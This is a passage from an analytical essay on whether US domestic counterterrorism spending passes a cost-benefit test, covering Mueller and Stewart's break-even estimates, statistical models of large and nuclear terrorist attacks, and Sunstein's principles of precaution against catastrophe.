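Mueller and Stewart reply that anyone who fears a nuclear attack should spend the money on preventing nuclear attacks. This seems right. Airport screeners and concrete barriers outside offices do little against a nuclear bomb, so assuming even a 45 percent risk reduction is far too generous in this case. Their 2008 report left out such weapons because governments try to stop them mainly by policing abroad and controlling the materials, and the spending it assessed covered neither.

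### The 2014 version

Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, redid the calculation after the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013, which killed three people and injured hundreds. They put the loss at about $500 million. Much of that was indirect loss from the many businesses that closed and the visitors who stayed away during the four-day search for the bombers. Boston's economy produces almost $1 billion a day, so a fall of 5 to 10 percent over four days costs between $200 million and $400 million. The 2009 shooting at the Fort Hood army base in Texas killed 13 people, but they put its loss at only $100 million because it caused little economic disruption or wider fear.

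Mueller and Stewart kept the $75 billion figure but assumed instead that the older defences and public alertness remove 45 percent of the risk and the new spending removes 50 percent. They also made clear that the starting point is a country with no counterterrorism measures at all. For the new spending to pay for itself, that country would have to face 300 Boston-size attacks a year, and the spending would have to stop 150 of them. For London-size attacks, the figures are 30 and 15 a year. For attacks like 11 September, there would have to be three every four years, and the spending would have to stop half of them.

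The figure of 150 attacks does not depend on how effective the spending is assumed to be. Raising the assumed risk reduction from 50 percent to 100 percent lowers the number of attacks that would have to occur without the spending from 300 to 150, but the spending must still stop 150 attacks to save $75 billion.

The assumptions can also be compared with what has happened. If all the measures together stop 95 percent of attacks, 15 of the 300 would still succeed each year, and the United States would suffer a Boston-size bombing about every three and a half weeks. In the twelve years after 11 September it suffered one. Either terrorists were attempting far fewer such attacks than the spending needed to break even, or the measures were stopping nearly all of them. The first explanation seems much more likely for attacks of this size. The comparison is of little use for the largest attacks,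 however. If there would otherwise be three attacks like 11 September every four years, and 5 percent succeeded, there would be one success about every 27 years, which is quite compatible with a quarter of a century without another.

### How many people terrorism kills

Mueller and Stewart used records from 1970 to 2007 to estimate an American's yearly chance of dying in a terrorist attack at about one in 3.5 million, even counting the deaths on 11 September. Mueller extended the period to 2015 in the Cato Institute's *Countering Terrorism in the United States* (2017) and got one in 4 million. Regulators often treat a yearly risk below one in a million as too small to be worth reducing, and start to consider a risk unacceptable at around one in 100,000. Terrorism would have to kill more than 3,000 Americans a year to reach the unacceptable level.

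The record behind these averages is uneven. Two attacks, 11 September and the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, account for 3,194 of the 3,338 deaths between 1970 and 2001. All the other attacks together killed fewer than five people a year on average.

The death toll since 2001 is uneven too, on a smaller scale. Mueller and Stewart found 54 cases over twelve years in which Islamist terrorists planned or carried out violence in the United States. The attackers killed 19 people, 16 of them with guns. Then a married couple shot and killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, and a gunman killed 49 at a nightclub in Orlando, Florida, six months later. By early 2017 Mueller put the average since 2001 at about seven deaths a year, roughly four times the average as of 2013.

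Attackers with other motives have also killed many people since then, including 11 at a synagogue in Pittsburgh in 2018, 23 at a shop in El Paso in 2019 and 10 at a supermarket in Buffalo in 2022. On 1 January 2025, a supporter of the Islamic State group drove a truck into a crowd in New Orleans and killed 14. These four attacks, among the deadliest of the period, killed 58 people in all. At $14.2 million each, the deaths represent a loss of about $820 million, or one percent of one year's added spending. This is the toll with the security measures in place, and defenders of the spending mainly dispute how much higher it would have been without them.

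Mueller also worked out how many deaths the spending would have to prevent. A study for the Department of Homeland Security had suggested valuing a death from terrorism at about twice the usual figure, because people dread it more, and he used $15 million per death. At that value, the $72 billion that the federal government spent on domestic counterterrorism in 2016 would have to prevent 4,800 deaths a year. In *Terror, Security, and Money*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) had put the number at nearly 11,500, which corresponds to about $6.5 million per life. Either way, the spending would have to prevent the equivalent of at least one 11 September every year.

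Some of the spending may also have caused deaths. If the estimate of 500 extra road deaths a year is even roughly right, airport delays have caused far more American deaths than Islamist terrorists have in the United States since 2001. The same money could have prevented deaths elsewhere. In 2008, Mueller and Stewart cited estimates that working smoke alarms in every home would save 890 lives a year for $178 million, about half a percent of the added security spending at the time.

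### How officials left out the probability

The Department of Homeland Security could have made these calculations itself. Michael Chertoff, who became its secretary in 2005, said risk should drive its priorities. But when Mueller and Stewart searched its published documents, they found only one numerical estimate of how much a measure reduced risk and none of how likely an attack was. The documents described the threat only in words such as "imminent" and "persistent". When government auditors asked the department for a full cost-benefit study of scanning every shipping container bound for the United States, it agreed the study would be useful but said it lacked the resources.

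Mueller and Stewart use the term "probability neglect" for five habits that let officials avoid considering how likely an attack is. The most familiar is focusing on the worst case, which the security analyst Bruce Schneier calls worst-case thinking. Talk of a nuclear bomb in Manhattan made the budget seem reasonable, but officials spent most of it on protection against much smaller attacks, such as bombs made by amateurs.

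The department also tended to add the probability of an attack to the loss instead of multiplying them. To decide which sites to protect, it often gave each one up to 80 points for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, and up to 20 for the likelihood of an attack. Suppose a dam scores 80 on the first measure and nobody will ever attack it, while a shop scores 30 and someone is certain to attack it. Multiplying would give the dam a risk of zero, but adding gives it 80 points to the shop's 50, so the dam receives protection it does not need.

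Officials also ranked places by relative risk without asking how large the risk was. New York is more likely to suffer a terrorist attack than Columbus, Ohio, but it is also more likely to suffer a tsunami. To decide whether to build a sea wall, New York would need to know how likely a tsunami is, not just that one is more likely there than in Columbus.

The remaining habits exaggerate the danger. Nearly half of federal homeland security spending went to protecting "critical infrastructure" and "key resources", which the department defined as things whose loss would be "debilitating" or would threaten the minimal operation of the economy or government. Mueller and Stewart point out that the economy and government both kept operating after 11 September, the most destructive terrorist attack in history. Officials also exaggerated the threat from the terrorists themselves. In its 2009 plan for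 protecting infrastructure, the department called them "relentless" and "patient", and Chertoff described the struggle as existential. Yet the FBI reported in 2005 that it had found no true al-Qaeda cell in the country, and one former intelligence officer counted fewer than 150 members in al-Qaeda's core.

Some of these habits are more accurately described as exaggeration than as ignoring probability. Overstating the importance of a target inflates the estimated loss, and overstating the skill of terrorists inflates the estimated probability. The distinction affects the remedy, because better evidence can correct an overestimate, but an official who leaves out probability altogether needs a better method.

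### The National Research Council's review

Congress had asked for an outside opinion, and the National Research Council gave one in its *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010). A committee of experts spent nearly two years examining six of the department's models and methods. The committee thought the models for floods, earthquakes and hurricanes were close to the best available, because the department had plenty of data and had checked the models against real events. It found none of the other methods good enough to support decisions, and concluded that "only low confidence" was justified in most of the department's risk analyses. The department's analysts seldom even mentioned uncertainty when they met the committee.

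Mueller and Stewart rely heavily on the review, but some of its criticisms apply to their own method. Like them, the department calculated risk by multiplying the threat, the vulnerability of the target and the consequences. The committee warned that this is often wrong for terrorism because the three affect one another. For example, a terrorist who finds one building well guarded can choose another. The committee recommended models in which the attacker adapts to the defences.

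This criticism weakens the break-even argument less than it weakens the department's estimates. To break even, $75 billion of spending has to prevent $75 billion of loss, however terrorists behave. If they move to easier targets, the spending reduces risk by less than Mueller and Stewart assumed, which makes it look worse. But adaptation could also make the spending look better, since terrorists might attack more often if they saw the government relax, and past attacks would then be a poor guide to what would happen without the measures.

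The committee also doubted that terrorism and natural disasters could be measured on a single scale, because attacks have social, psychological and political effects that are hard to quantify. This is a more serious objection to comparing terrorism with bathtubs and smoke alarms. Someone who thinks murder by a terrorist is worse than an accidental drowning can reasonably pay more to prevent it. But to justify the most generous of the 2008 figures, $64 million per life saved, she would have to think it more than four times as bad as the deaths that the Department of Transportation tries to prevent, or more than 40 times as bad at the best estimate of $617 million.

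### Which measures passed

Some security measures can pass the test even if the budget as a whole fails it. The best example is the reinforced cockpit door, which Mueller and Stewart consider clearly worth its cost. The hijackers of 2001 needed control of the aircraft to use them as weapons, and a strong door makes it difficult to take control, at a modest price. Mueller and Stewart also approve of the programme that trains volunteer pilots to carry guns.

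Mueller and Stewart judged that air marshals, the armed officers who travel among the passengers, failed the test. They thought full-body scanners failed too, although in 2011 they had called them only "questionable at best". The scanners alone were to cost $1.2 billion a year. Together, the scanners and marshals cost nearly as much as all the FBI's counterterrorism work, but Mueller and Stewart thought they reduced the risk only negligibly more than the alternatives did. This is largely because each measure can only reduce the risk left by those before it. If, hypothetically, the doors, crew and passengers would already defeat 19 hijackings out of 20, a marshal could prevent at most the one that remains.

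Protecting ordinary office buildings failed by the widest margin. Its benefits would exceed its costs only if a sizeable attack on a given building were about a thousand times more likely than it is. Insurance prices are some evidence that the risk is low. In 2009 the typical premium for terrorism cover on a $303 million property was $9,541 a year, which implies an annual chance of less than one in 30,000 that terrorists would destroy it. But the federal government had agreed to share insurers' losses from terrorism, so the premium may understate the risk.

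The FBI, which was spending about $3 billion a year on counterterrorism, does better on the test. If this spending reduced the risk by 90 percent, as Mueller and Stewart assume, it would pay for itself by preventing about six Boston-size attacks a year or six London-size attacks a decade. It would also pay for itself if, without it, there would be one attack like 11 September every 60 years. That last condition is at least believable, because the United States has suffered one such attack since 1970. But 90 percent is a generous guess, and at 50 percent there would have to be such an attack about every 33 years without the FBI's work. Mueller and Stewart let readers decide whether the spending is justified, but they are sure that the FBI is a better use of money than marshals and scanners, because detectives can work on any kind of plot and move to a new threat quickly.

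Mueller and Stewart wrote in their 2016 book *Chasing Ghosts* that the police and intelligence agencies had followed up more than ten million tips since 2001, and that fewer than one in 10,000 was a real lead. For ten million tips, that is fewer than 1,000 real leads. These figures show how much work officials take on when they feel obliged to pursue every suspicion. The low success rate does not by itself show waste, because a tip may take only a few minutes to check and a single real one could prevent a bombing.

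Their 2017 book on aviation examines each layer of security, from police intelligence to armed pilots. In a summary, the Cato Institute's *Are We Safe Enough?* (2017), Mueller reported that with all the layers in place, a group of terrorists would have about a one in 50 chance of bombing an airliner and a one in 150 chance of hijacking it. These figures are probably too high, because the model does not account for the terrorists' incompetence. Aviation security cost about $10 billion a year, according to the Mershon Center's *Mueller, Stewart publish new book on airline security* (2017). Mueller and Stewart concluded that the government could get the same safety for much less by moving money from expensive layers that add little to cheaper ones that add more. They also favoured PreCheck, which gives approved passengers a quicker inspection, and estimated that it saved $100 million a year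 and slightly improved security.

Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, made a similar complaint the week the book appeared. They criticised the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) for having no coherent way to compare the cost and effectiveness of its measures, or to judge how much they deterred attacks. The TSA did have a tool for this, but it was secret and covered only some layers of security.

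In July 2025 the Department of Homeland Security stopped making most passengers take off their shoes at airport checkpoints, a practice prompted by Reid's attempted shoe bombing in 2001. It kept the body scanners and the limits on liquids. Kristi Noem, then the secretary, said that screening technology had improved and that airports had several other layers of security. Mueller and Stewart reason similarly, valuing a precaution only for what it adds to the others.

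## Answers to the cost-benefit case: rare large attacks, deterrence and fear

Mueller and Stewart's conclusion assumes that terrorism will stay about as rare and as small as it has been. Some critics reply that the worst attacks are too rare to show up in a short record, or that the security spending has kept attacks rare and small. Others accept the record but say that the calculation gives too little weight to fear.

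### Rare attacks and the average

Mueller and Stewart point out that in the years after 11 September 2001, Islamist extremists killed 200 to 300 people a year worldwide outside war zones, while about 320 Americans a year drowned in the bath. That count of terrorism deaths leaves out 11 September, the attack that prompted the spending. They also put an American's yearly chance of dying in a terrorist attack at one in 3.5 million. That average includes 11 September and still comes to only about 85 deaths a year.

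Any such average is less reliable for terrorism than for bathtub drownings. People drown in bathtubs one at a time, so the total changes little from year to year. The sizes of terrorist attacks have a heavy-tailed distribution, so a short record will probably miss the largest attacks.

In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) asked how surprising 11 September was, given all the other attacks. They took a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007, removed the one on New York, and fitted curves to the rest. The largest remaining attack, a set of truck bombs in Sinjar, Iraq, in 2007, killed about 500 people.

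Their main curve is a power law, in which attacks become rarer by the same factor each time the death toll increases tenfold. For attacks that killed at least ten people, it is roughly:

share of attacks that kill at least x people = (10 ÷ x)^1.4

An attack that is ten times as deadly is therefore about 25 times as rare. The database contains 994 attacks with at least ten deaths, so the formula predicts about 40 with at least 100 deaths and between one and two with at least 1,000. It predicts 0.38 attacks with at least 2,749 deaths, the toll the database records for New York, which means about a 32 percent chance of at least one attack that deadly.

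Clauset and Woodard then allowed for error by refitting the curve to 10,000 random resamplings of the data, and they tried two other curves on which large attacks are less common. Their estimates of the chance of an attack as large as 11 September over the 40 years ranged from 11 to 35 percent. The uncertainty is wider than that range, because the 90 percent confidence interval around the highest estimate runs from 18 to 67 percent. But none of the curves makes an attack of that size extremely unlikely.

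Other statisticians doubted the assumption that attacks are independent draws from a single unchanging distribution, as Paddock (2013) reports in *Editorial*. White (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, uses presidential assassinations to show how such forecasts can go wrong. Nobody had assassinated an American president before 1865, so a forecaster in 1864 would have expected no such deaths over the next 40 years, but assassins killed three presidents in that time. A forecaster in 1902, extrapolating from those three, would have expected about five more in the new century, and there has been one. Clauset and Woodard concede in their reply, *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2013), that statistics alone cannot settle which curve is right. They give some priority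 to the power law because it was the only one for which anyone had published an explanation.

Under the formula above, the heavy tail weakens the bathtub comparison only slightly. Attacks at least as large as the one on New York would kill about 9,600 people on average, and with 0.38 of them expected in 40 years, they would add about 90 deaths a year worldwide. But this result is very sensitive to the exponent. For international attacks, where attacker and target come from different countries, the exponent is about 0.9 instead of 1.4, and below 1 the formula has no finite average. The true average must be finite because the world's population is finite, but it could depend mostly on attacks larger than any yet seen.

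Clauset and Woodard used only attacks before 1998, nearly all of them international, to estimate a 47.5 percent chance of an attack as large as 11 September over 40 years, or about 1.6 percent a year worldwide. The post-9/11 security spending cannot have lowered that estimate, because the data predate it. To pay for itself by preventing such attacks, the spending would have to stop three every eight years in the United States alone, more than 20 times the estimated worldwide rate. Another attack on that scale is therefore quite plausible, but the spending still costs more than it saves unless the loss from such an attack is much greater than $200 billion.

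For 2012 to 2021, they forecast a 19 to 46 percent chance of another attack that size somewhere in the world, if terrorists continued to carry out about 2,000 deadly attacks a year. None happened, which is consistent with those odds. But Islamic State fighters murdered more than 1,000 captured Iraqi cadets near Tikrit in June 2014, and the Hamas-led attack on Israel in October 2023 killed about 1,200 people. Each killed at least twice as many people as the Sinjar bombing.

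### How likely is a terrorist nuclear bomb?

The loss could be much greater than $200 billion if terrorists got a nuclear weapon. Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, a Harvard researcher and former White House adviser, supposes that two groups in the world are capable of trying. Each has a 30 percent chance per year of making a serious attempt to get a weapon or the material for one, so there are 0.6 attempts a year. A group can choose among four routes:

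| Route | Chance that the group chooses it | Chance that it works | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Theft by insiders | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Black market | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Gift or sale by a state | 20% | 5% | 1% |

The products add up to a 20 percent chance of getting the material. The group then has a 40 percent chance of turning it into a working bomb and a 70 percent chance of delivering and exploding it, so the whole attempt succeeds 5.6 percent of the time. At 0.6 attempts a year, the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world is 3.4 percent a year, or 29 percent over ten years. Bunn puts the loss from an attack at $4 trillion, which makes the expected loss well over $100 billion a year.

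He calls these inputs "one plausible estimate" and invites readers to try their own. The 29 percent happens to match the average answer in a 2005 survey of 85 national security experts, which CBS News reports. But the survey asked about any nuclear attack within ten years, and roughly a fifth of the experts did not expect it to come from terrorists.

Mueller reached a much lower figure in his 2010 book *Atomic Obsession*. He counted about twenty obstacles a group would have to overcome, such as finding the material, avoiding police stings and recruiting experts who would keep quiet. If a group had an even chance of overcoming each one, its chance of overcoming all of them would be about one in a million. With that figure in place of 5.6 percent, Bunn's model gives an expected loss of about $2 million a year.

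Mueller and Bunn both multiply probabilities, but their estimates differ by a factor of nearly 60,000. If a group had an 87 percent chance of overcoming each of Mueller's twenty obstacles, instead of 50 percent, it would succeed about as often as Bunn supposes. Michael Levi, another specialist, showed that a group with an 80 percent chance of overcoming each of ten obstacles would have about an 11 percent chance of success. The gap therefore comes from different assumptions about how likely a capable group is to overcome a typical obstacle and how many obstacles there are.

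Neither method deserves much trust. Mueller's answer depends on how finely he divides the plot. If he split each obstacle into two and again assumed even chances, the result would fall to one in a trillion, although the plot would be no harder. The obstacles are also related, since a group that has already stolen uranium and smuggled it across a border is probably better than most at the remaining steps. Bunn, by contrast, uses a single guess of 40 percent to cover the many tasks involved in building the bomb, and it is easy to guess too high that way.

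Bunn has a little evidence for his inputs. He counts three to six known attempts to get nuclear weapons or material in the previous fifteen years, which suggests that each of two groups has a 10 to 20 percent chance of making an attempt in a given year. He uses 30 percent to allow for undetected attempts. With 15 percent, the ten-year figure falls to 16 percent. If he instead halves the chance of success on every route and the chance of building a working bomb, the ten-year figure falls to 8 percent. He knows of no confirmed case in which terrorists stole material for a bomb.

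Some research reactors that used highly enriched uranium had only a night watchman and a chain-link fence. In *The Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, Bunn (2008) told the Senate that two armed teams had attacked Pelindaba, a South African site that held hundreds of kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, in November 2007. The raid showed that people will attack such sites, though it does not show that the attackers wanted the uranium.

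In 2004, Graham Allison, a professor of government at Harvard, made the bolder forecast that without significant new precautions, terrorists would more likely than not explode a nuclear bomb somewhere within ten years. According to Allison (2018), in *Nuclear Terrorism*, he bet colleagues $51 to their $49 that it would happen before the end of 2014. He lost but stood by the estimate, because a coin with a 51 percent chance of heads will often land tails. He then gave odds of at least 51 percent for the decade ending in 2024, and again no such attack occurred.

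He is right that one lost bet proves little, but two provide some evidence. Suppose that in 2004 someone thought Allison's 51 percent and a sceptic's one percent were equally likely to be right. Two decades without an attack had a 24 percent chance if Allison was right and a 98 percent chance if the sceptic was, so that person should now think the sceptic about four times as likely to be right. The record counts less against Bunn's 29 percent, which implied about an even chance of two quiet decades. It can't help us choose between one percent and one in a million, because two quiet decades were almost certain on either figure.

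The second forecast is harder to defend than the first. By 2018, Allison could list many improvements. Governments had, for example, removed all weapons-usable material from more than a dozen countries and closed or converted more than 50 research reactors. He also listed dangers that had grown, including North Korea's arsenal and the end of nuclear security cooperation between the United States and Russia. After weighing these, he arrived at the same 51 percent, which he attributed to his gut. He admitted that he might have "slipped from analysis to advocacy".

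Even Bunn's estimate does little to justify the domestic security budget. Mueller and Stewart found that the new spending would be justified if the threat to Grand Central were 3.3 percent a year. Bunn's figure is barely higher, at 3.4 percent a year, and it covers the whole world. It would justify the spending only if every such bomb went off in midtown Manhattan and the new measures stopped nearly half of them. If the true figure is 8 percent a decade, the risk falls short of the threshold by a factor of four.

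Spending on nuclear security itself does much better. Suppose that better guarding halved the success rate of thefts, made black-market purchases 40 percent less likely to work and discouraged a fifth of attempts. In Bunn's model, the ten-year probability would then drop from 29 percent to about 14 percent, a benefit of roughly $75 billion a year. Bunn told CBS News that "even a 1 percent chance over the next 10 years is a huge risk". Cheney also took 1 percent risks seriously, but his rule treats them as certainties, while Bunn multiplies the probability by the loss. For a 1 percent chance, he gets an expected loss of $4 billion a year, which would justify a serious campaign to lock up uranium but only about a twentieth of the added domestic spending.

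### Whether the spending kept the toll low

The number of deaths may be low because the security measures work. Mueller and Stewart accept this possibility. They reply that, without the measures, the toll would have to rise thirty-five-fold to reach the level regulators find unacceptable, the equivalent of eighteen Oklahoma City bombings a year. The two judge that the plots uncovered since 2001 would have killed far fewer people even if every one had succeeded.

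This is a harsh test, because governments can sensibly pay to reduce a risk that is far below the level considered unacceptable. The barrier on the mountain road was worth building even though it would save only one life every twenty years.

The dates of the data are better evidence. The one-in-3.5-million average covers 1970 to 2007, and the new spending did not exist for 32 of those 38 years, so it cannot be the main reason the average is low. A defender of the spending has to argue that the danger rose sharply around 2001 and that the spending then reduced it.

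Many officials thought the danger had risen. Intelligence agencies estimated that there might be 5,000 al-Qaeda operatives in the United States, and Rudy Giuliani, then mayor of New York, expected dozens of attacks over many years. Mueller and Stewart answer that experts often mistake an extreme event for the start of a trend. After a cult released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, the historian Walter Laqueur wrote that some terrorist groups "almost certainly" would use weapons of mass destruction in the foreseeable future. Fifteen years later, Mueller and Stewart treated that as a failed prediction.

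The months after 11 September are also hard to reconcile with the defence. Mueller and Stewart point out that there were few plots even then, before most of the new measures were working. If thousands of terrorists had been waiting, that would have been their best chance. Allison instead attributes the quiet to the United States destroying al-Qaeda's headquarters and training camps and killing or capturing most of its leaders. He may well be right, but most of that action took place abroad and was paid for with money outside the $75 billion.

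Some would-be terrorists may have given up because the targets were too well guarded. Mueller and Stewart reply that anyone determined to kill people can easily find another target, so security deters mainly the half-hearted. For example, plotters who wanted to attack the military usually chose recruiting offices in cities over guarded bases. James Loy, a former deputy secretary of homeland security, saw the same adaptability as a reason for strong defences, saying that terrorists had turned to shoe bombs once airlines strengthened their cockpit doors. Mueller and Stewart answer that few airlines had fitted the stronger doors by December 2001, when Richard Reid boarded his flight with a shoe bomb, and that a cockpit door does not protect against a bomb.

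They are right about the cockpit doors, but they underestimate how much it matters that attackers change targets. An attacker who drives a truck into a crowd because he cannot get control of an airliner may kill a dozen people instead of thousands. Measures that push attackers towards less deadly methods can therefore do a lot of good without reducing the number of attacks. It is unclear how much of that good comes from the expensive measures, since the doors and the passengers already do much to keep hijackers out of the cockpit.

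Officials have also claimed that they stopped many plots they cannot talk about. Mueller and Stewart think such claims come partly from the "Threat Matrix", a daily list of thousands of leads that top officials read. Tenet wrote that believing even half of it could drive a person crazy. When Dana Priest of The Washington Post asked officials for examples of secret successes, even in general terms, they gave her none. Secrecy could explain their silence in that case, but agencies have usually been eager to announce the plots they foil.

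Prosecutors may have brought some of the hidden cases to court on charges other than terrorism. By one FBI estimate, only one terrorism case in four leads to terrorism charges, and prosecutors use immigration or other minor charges for the rest. Some of those people served short sentences and went free, but none of them appears among the 54 later cases that Mueller and Stewart studied. Either they had never been terrorists or a brief arrest deterred them.

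Foiled plots that the government kept secret could justify the spending only if some of them were large. To be worth its cost, the spending would have to prevent 150 attacks a year like the Boston bombing, and there are too few secret plots to reach that number. Preventing three attacks on the scale of 11 September every eight years would also be enough, and the public might not know about all of them. But it is hard to believe that the government would announce amateurs' plots to blow up a bridge and keep quiet about the plots that would have justified its whole budget.

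One possible objection is that the police catch only the stupid terrorists. Mueller and Stewart reply that the clever ones, if they existed, had done nothing for more than a decade, and suggest that clever people tend to realise that killing random civilians will harm their cause. Allison agrees that terrorists have mostly lacked skill. Al-Qaeda's advances in bomb-making seem to come from a single man, Ibrahim al-Asiri, he notes, and few plotters have matched Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned 11 September. But he concludes that if so much depends on one or two people, the danger could change very quickly. Mueller and Stewart's answer is good evidence that there is no large group of capable terrorists in hiding, but weak evidence about whether a capable terrorist will emerge in the next thirty years.

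According to Mueller and Stewart, Britain, Canada and Australia each spend proportionately much less than half as much on domestic security as the United States, even though Britain seems to face a greater threat from its own residents than the United States does. None of the three has suffered anything close to 11 September. This rough comparison counts against the idea that only American levels of spending hold terrorism down. It does not prove that America could have saved half its money, since Britain began with strong defences after decades of fighting the IRA.

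### The price of fear

People dread terrorism more than car crashes, and a fair calculation might have to count that dread. A 2010 study for the Department of Homeland Security, by Lisa Robinson and four colleagues, suggested doubling the value usually placed on preventing one death, which is $6 million to $7 million, when the death would be from terrorism. Mueller and Stewart prefer the usual value, and add economic, social and psychological damage separately for each kind of attack.

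The case for doubling the value placed on preventing a terrorism death is stronger than they allow. If people will pay twice as much to avoid dying in a terrorist attack as to avoid dying in a car crash, the usual method of valuing a statistical life supports the higher figure. But it is hard to know why people would pay more. They may think death by terrorism is worse, or they may greatly overestimate its likelihood. An analyst who treats that overestimate as a preference reintroduces probability neglect into the calculation.

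Doubling the value placed on each life makes little difference for the largest attacks, raising the loss from 11 September from $200 billion to $220 billion. It matters most for shootings, in which deaths make up nearly all the loss. Doubling the value of the thirteen lives lost at Fort Hood would nearly double the loss, and the spending would then have to stop about 390 such attacks a year, instead of 750, to justify its cost.

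Fear also does damage. Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate that 2,300 extra Americans died on the roads by the end of 2003 because fear of flying and the inconvenience of airport screening led people to drive. If visible security persuades nervous people to fly, it can save lives even if it stops no attacks. It might also make people feel better, which has some value. The added $75 billion was about $240 a year per American, and if everyone would willingly have paid that much for peace of mind, the spending would have passed a cost-benefit test even if it prevented no attacks.

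That defence works only if the spending made people feel safer, and there is little sign that it did. Allison reports that sixteen years after the attacks, more than 80 percent of Americans expected another major attack soon, and half expected terrorists to kill them or a member of their family. People might have been even more afraid without the guards and scanners, but the government was also frightening them. In 2004, for example, Attorney General John Ashcroft announced that al-Qaeda's arrangements for a major attack on the United States were 90 percent complete, but no such attack followed.

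Mueller and Stewart would rather officials told people the odds, which costs almost nothing. They praise Michael Bloomberg, who as mayor of New York told people to "get a life" and said that lightning was more likely to kill them than terrorism. It is not clear that this works either. Gregory Treverton, a risk analyst at RAND, used to tell worried audiences that their chance of dying in an attack was essentially zero, but he found that this did not satisfy them. Mueller and Stewart say they cannot see why. But if accurate odds don't reassure people, they are no substitute for something that does.

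The most expensive effect of fear may be how a frightened government responds. After 11 September the United States fought two long wars, which the usual $200 billion estimate of the attacks' cost leaves out. Mueller and Stewart calculate that the new security spending would pay for itself if, without it, an attack that set off a war as costly as the one in Iraq would happen about once every thirty years. Of the cases they consider, this one comes closest to justifying the spending. They treat it as extreme, but it resembles what happened, since the United States suffered one attack of that kind between 1970 and 2001.

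Mueller and Stewart answer that a government worried about overreacting should learn not to overreact. Ronald Reagan withdrew American troops from Lebanon after a suicide bomber killed 241 of them in 1983, and voters re-elected him the next year. Mueller and Stewart add that security spending did not take the place of war after 2001, because the United States spent more on security and also went to war. Their advice not to overreact is good for a president, but a security official has no say in whether the country goes to war and has to plan for its likely reaction. Later attacks, such as those at Fort Hood and San Bernardino, did not lead to new invasions, but they were far too small to show what would follow another attack like 11 September.

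## Special precaution for catastrophic and irreversible harm

Some writers take a position between the one percent doctrine and Mueller and Stewart's cost-benefit test. They would not treat a small chance of disaster as a certainty, but they think disasters that are irreversible or would ruin a whole society call for more protection than their expected loss alone would justify.

Cass Sunstein, the Harvard legal scholar whose work on worst-case thinking Waldron reviewed, has developed this position most fully. His 2007 book *Worst-Case Scenarios* proposed separate principles for irreversible harm and catastrophic harm.

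### Paying to keep options open

Sunstein thinks governments should pay something to keep their options open when a harm is irreversible and nobody yet knows how likely it is. Economists call the amount worth paying the "option value."

Suppose a developer wants to drain a marsh and build on it. The project would be worth $10 million to the town, but there is a 40 percent chance that the marsh keeps the town's water clean, in which case losing it would cost $20 million. Building now has an expected value of $2 million ($10 million − 40% × $20 million), so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But a survey could determine within a year whether the marsh keeps the water clean. If the town waits, it will build only if the marsh does not, so it has a 60 percent chance of gaining $10 million, or $6 million on average. Waiting is worth $4 million more than building now, and the town should accept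 any delay that costs less than that.

The whole $4 million comes from avoiding a mistake the town could not correct. If engineers could restore the marsh cheaply, or if the town would learn nothing from the survey, it would have little reason to wait.

Option value supports cheap investigations, like questioning Mahmood, but it does not always support precautions, because they can be irreversible too. A country that invades another to remove a possible weapon cannot undo the invasion if the weapon turns out not to exist.

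### A margin against catastrophe

Sunstein's principle for catastrophes starts from expected loss. Officials should take a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths at least as seriously as the certain loss of 200 lives, which has the same expected toll, even if the public ignores the risk. They should also allow for the further damage that very large disasters cause. An epidemic that kills a third of a country's people would probably do more than ten times the harm of one that kills a thirtieth, because the survivors would also lose much of their government, trade and medical care. Officials may be risk-averse and pay for a margin of safety, but they still have to count the cost of each precaution and choose the cheapest one that works.

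The principle does not fix the size of the margin, though the theory of risk aversion offers a rough estimate. Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth four times as much to people whose incomes have halved. If a disaster destroys a share *f* of a country's income, its dollar loss then understates the harm by this factor:

multiplier = 1 ÷ (1 − *f*)

The estimated cost of a disaster that destroys half of income should be doubled, while the cost of one that destroys one percent needs almost no adjustment. The $5 trillion nuclear explosion at Grand Central that Mueller and Stewart consider would have cost about a third of a year's American output at the time, so its multiplier is about 1.5. At a one percent annual chance of the explosion, that raises the benefit of the added security spending from $22.5 billion to about $34 billion, which is still less than half of its $75 billion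 cost. The multiplier would have to be 3.3 for the spending to be justified.

The certainty rule in effect multiplies every one percent risk by 100. By this formula, a multiplier of 100 is right only for a disaster that destroys 99 percent of income.

### When nobody can give a probability

All the calculations above need a probability. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they cannot. Sunstein stresses in *Averting Catastrophe* (2021) that Knightian uncertainty is real, and he suggests in a later article, *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, that it may apply to artificial intelligence. The article's discussion of Keynes, *‘We simply do not know’*, includes an example from the philosopher Jon Elster. A political scientist could probably state the odds that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody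 would act on the number.

Maximin is a rule for choosing when probabilities are unknown, and it favours the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein uses an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in which option A leads either to $100 or to being shot, and option B leads either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. Maximin favours B, because a slap on the wrist is less bad than being shot. B looks much more sensible when the probabilities are unknown, but someone who knew that the chance of being shot was one in 10 million, and that B would almost certainly lead to the slap, might well prefer A.

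The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin makes most sense when people cannot assign reliable probabilities, care very little about the gains they would give up, and can hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, and he thinks climate change meets all four conditions.

Sunstein (2020) is more doubtful. In *Maximin*, he calls the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general because it is likely to make people worse off, but he allows some exceptions. If the worst case is fairly likely, or so bad that its expected loss exceeds the cost of removing it, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already recommend removing it. Maximin can add something to that analysis when the distribution of outcomes has a heavy tail or when nobody can assign probabilities. Even then, he sees a difficulty if removing the danger would be very expensive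 or mean giving up very large gains.

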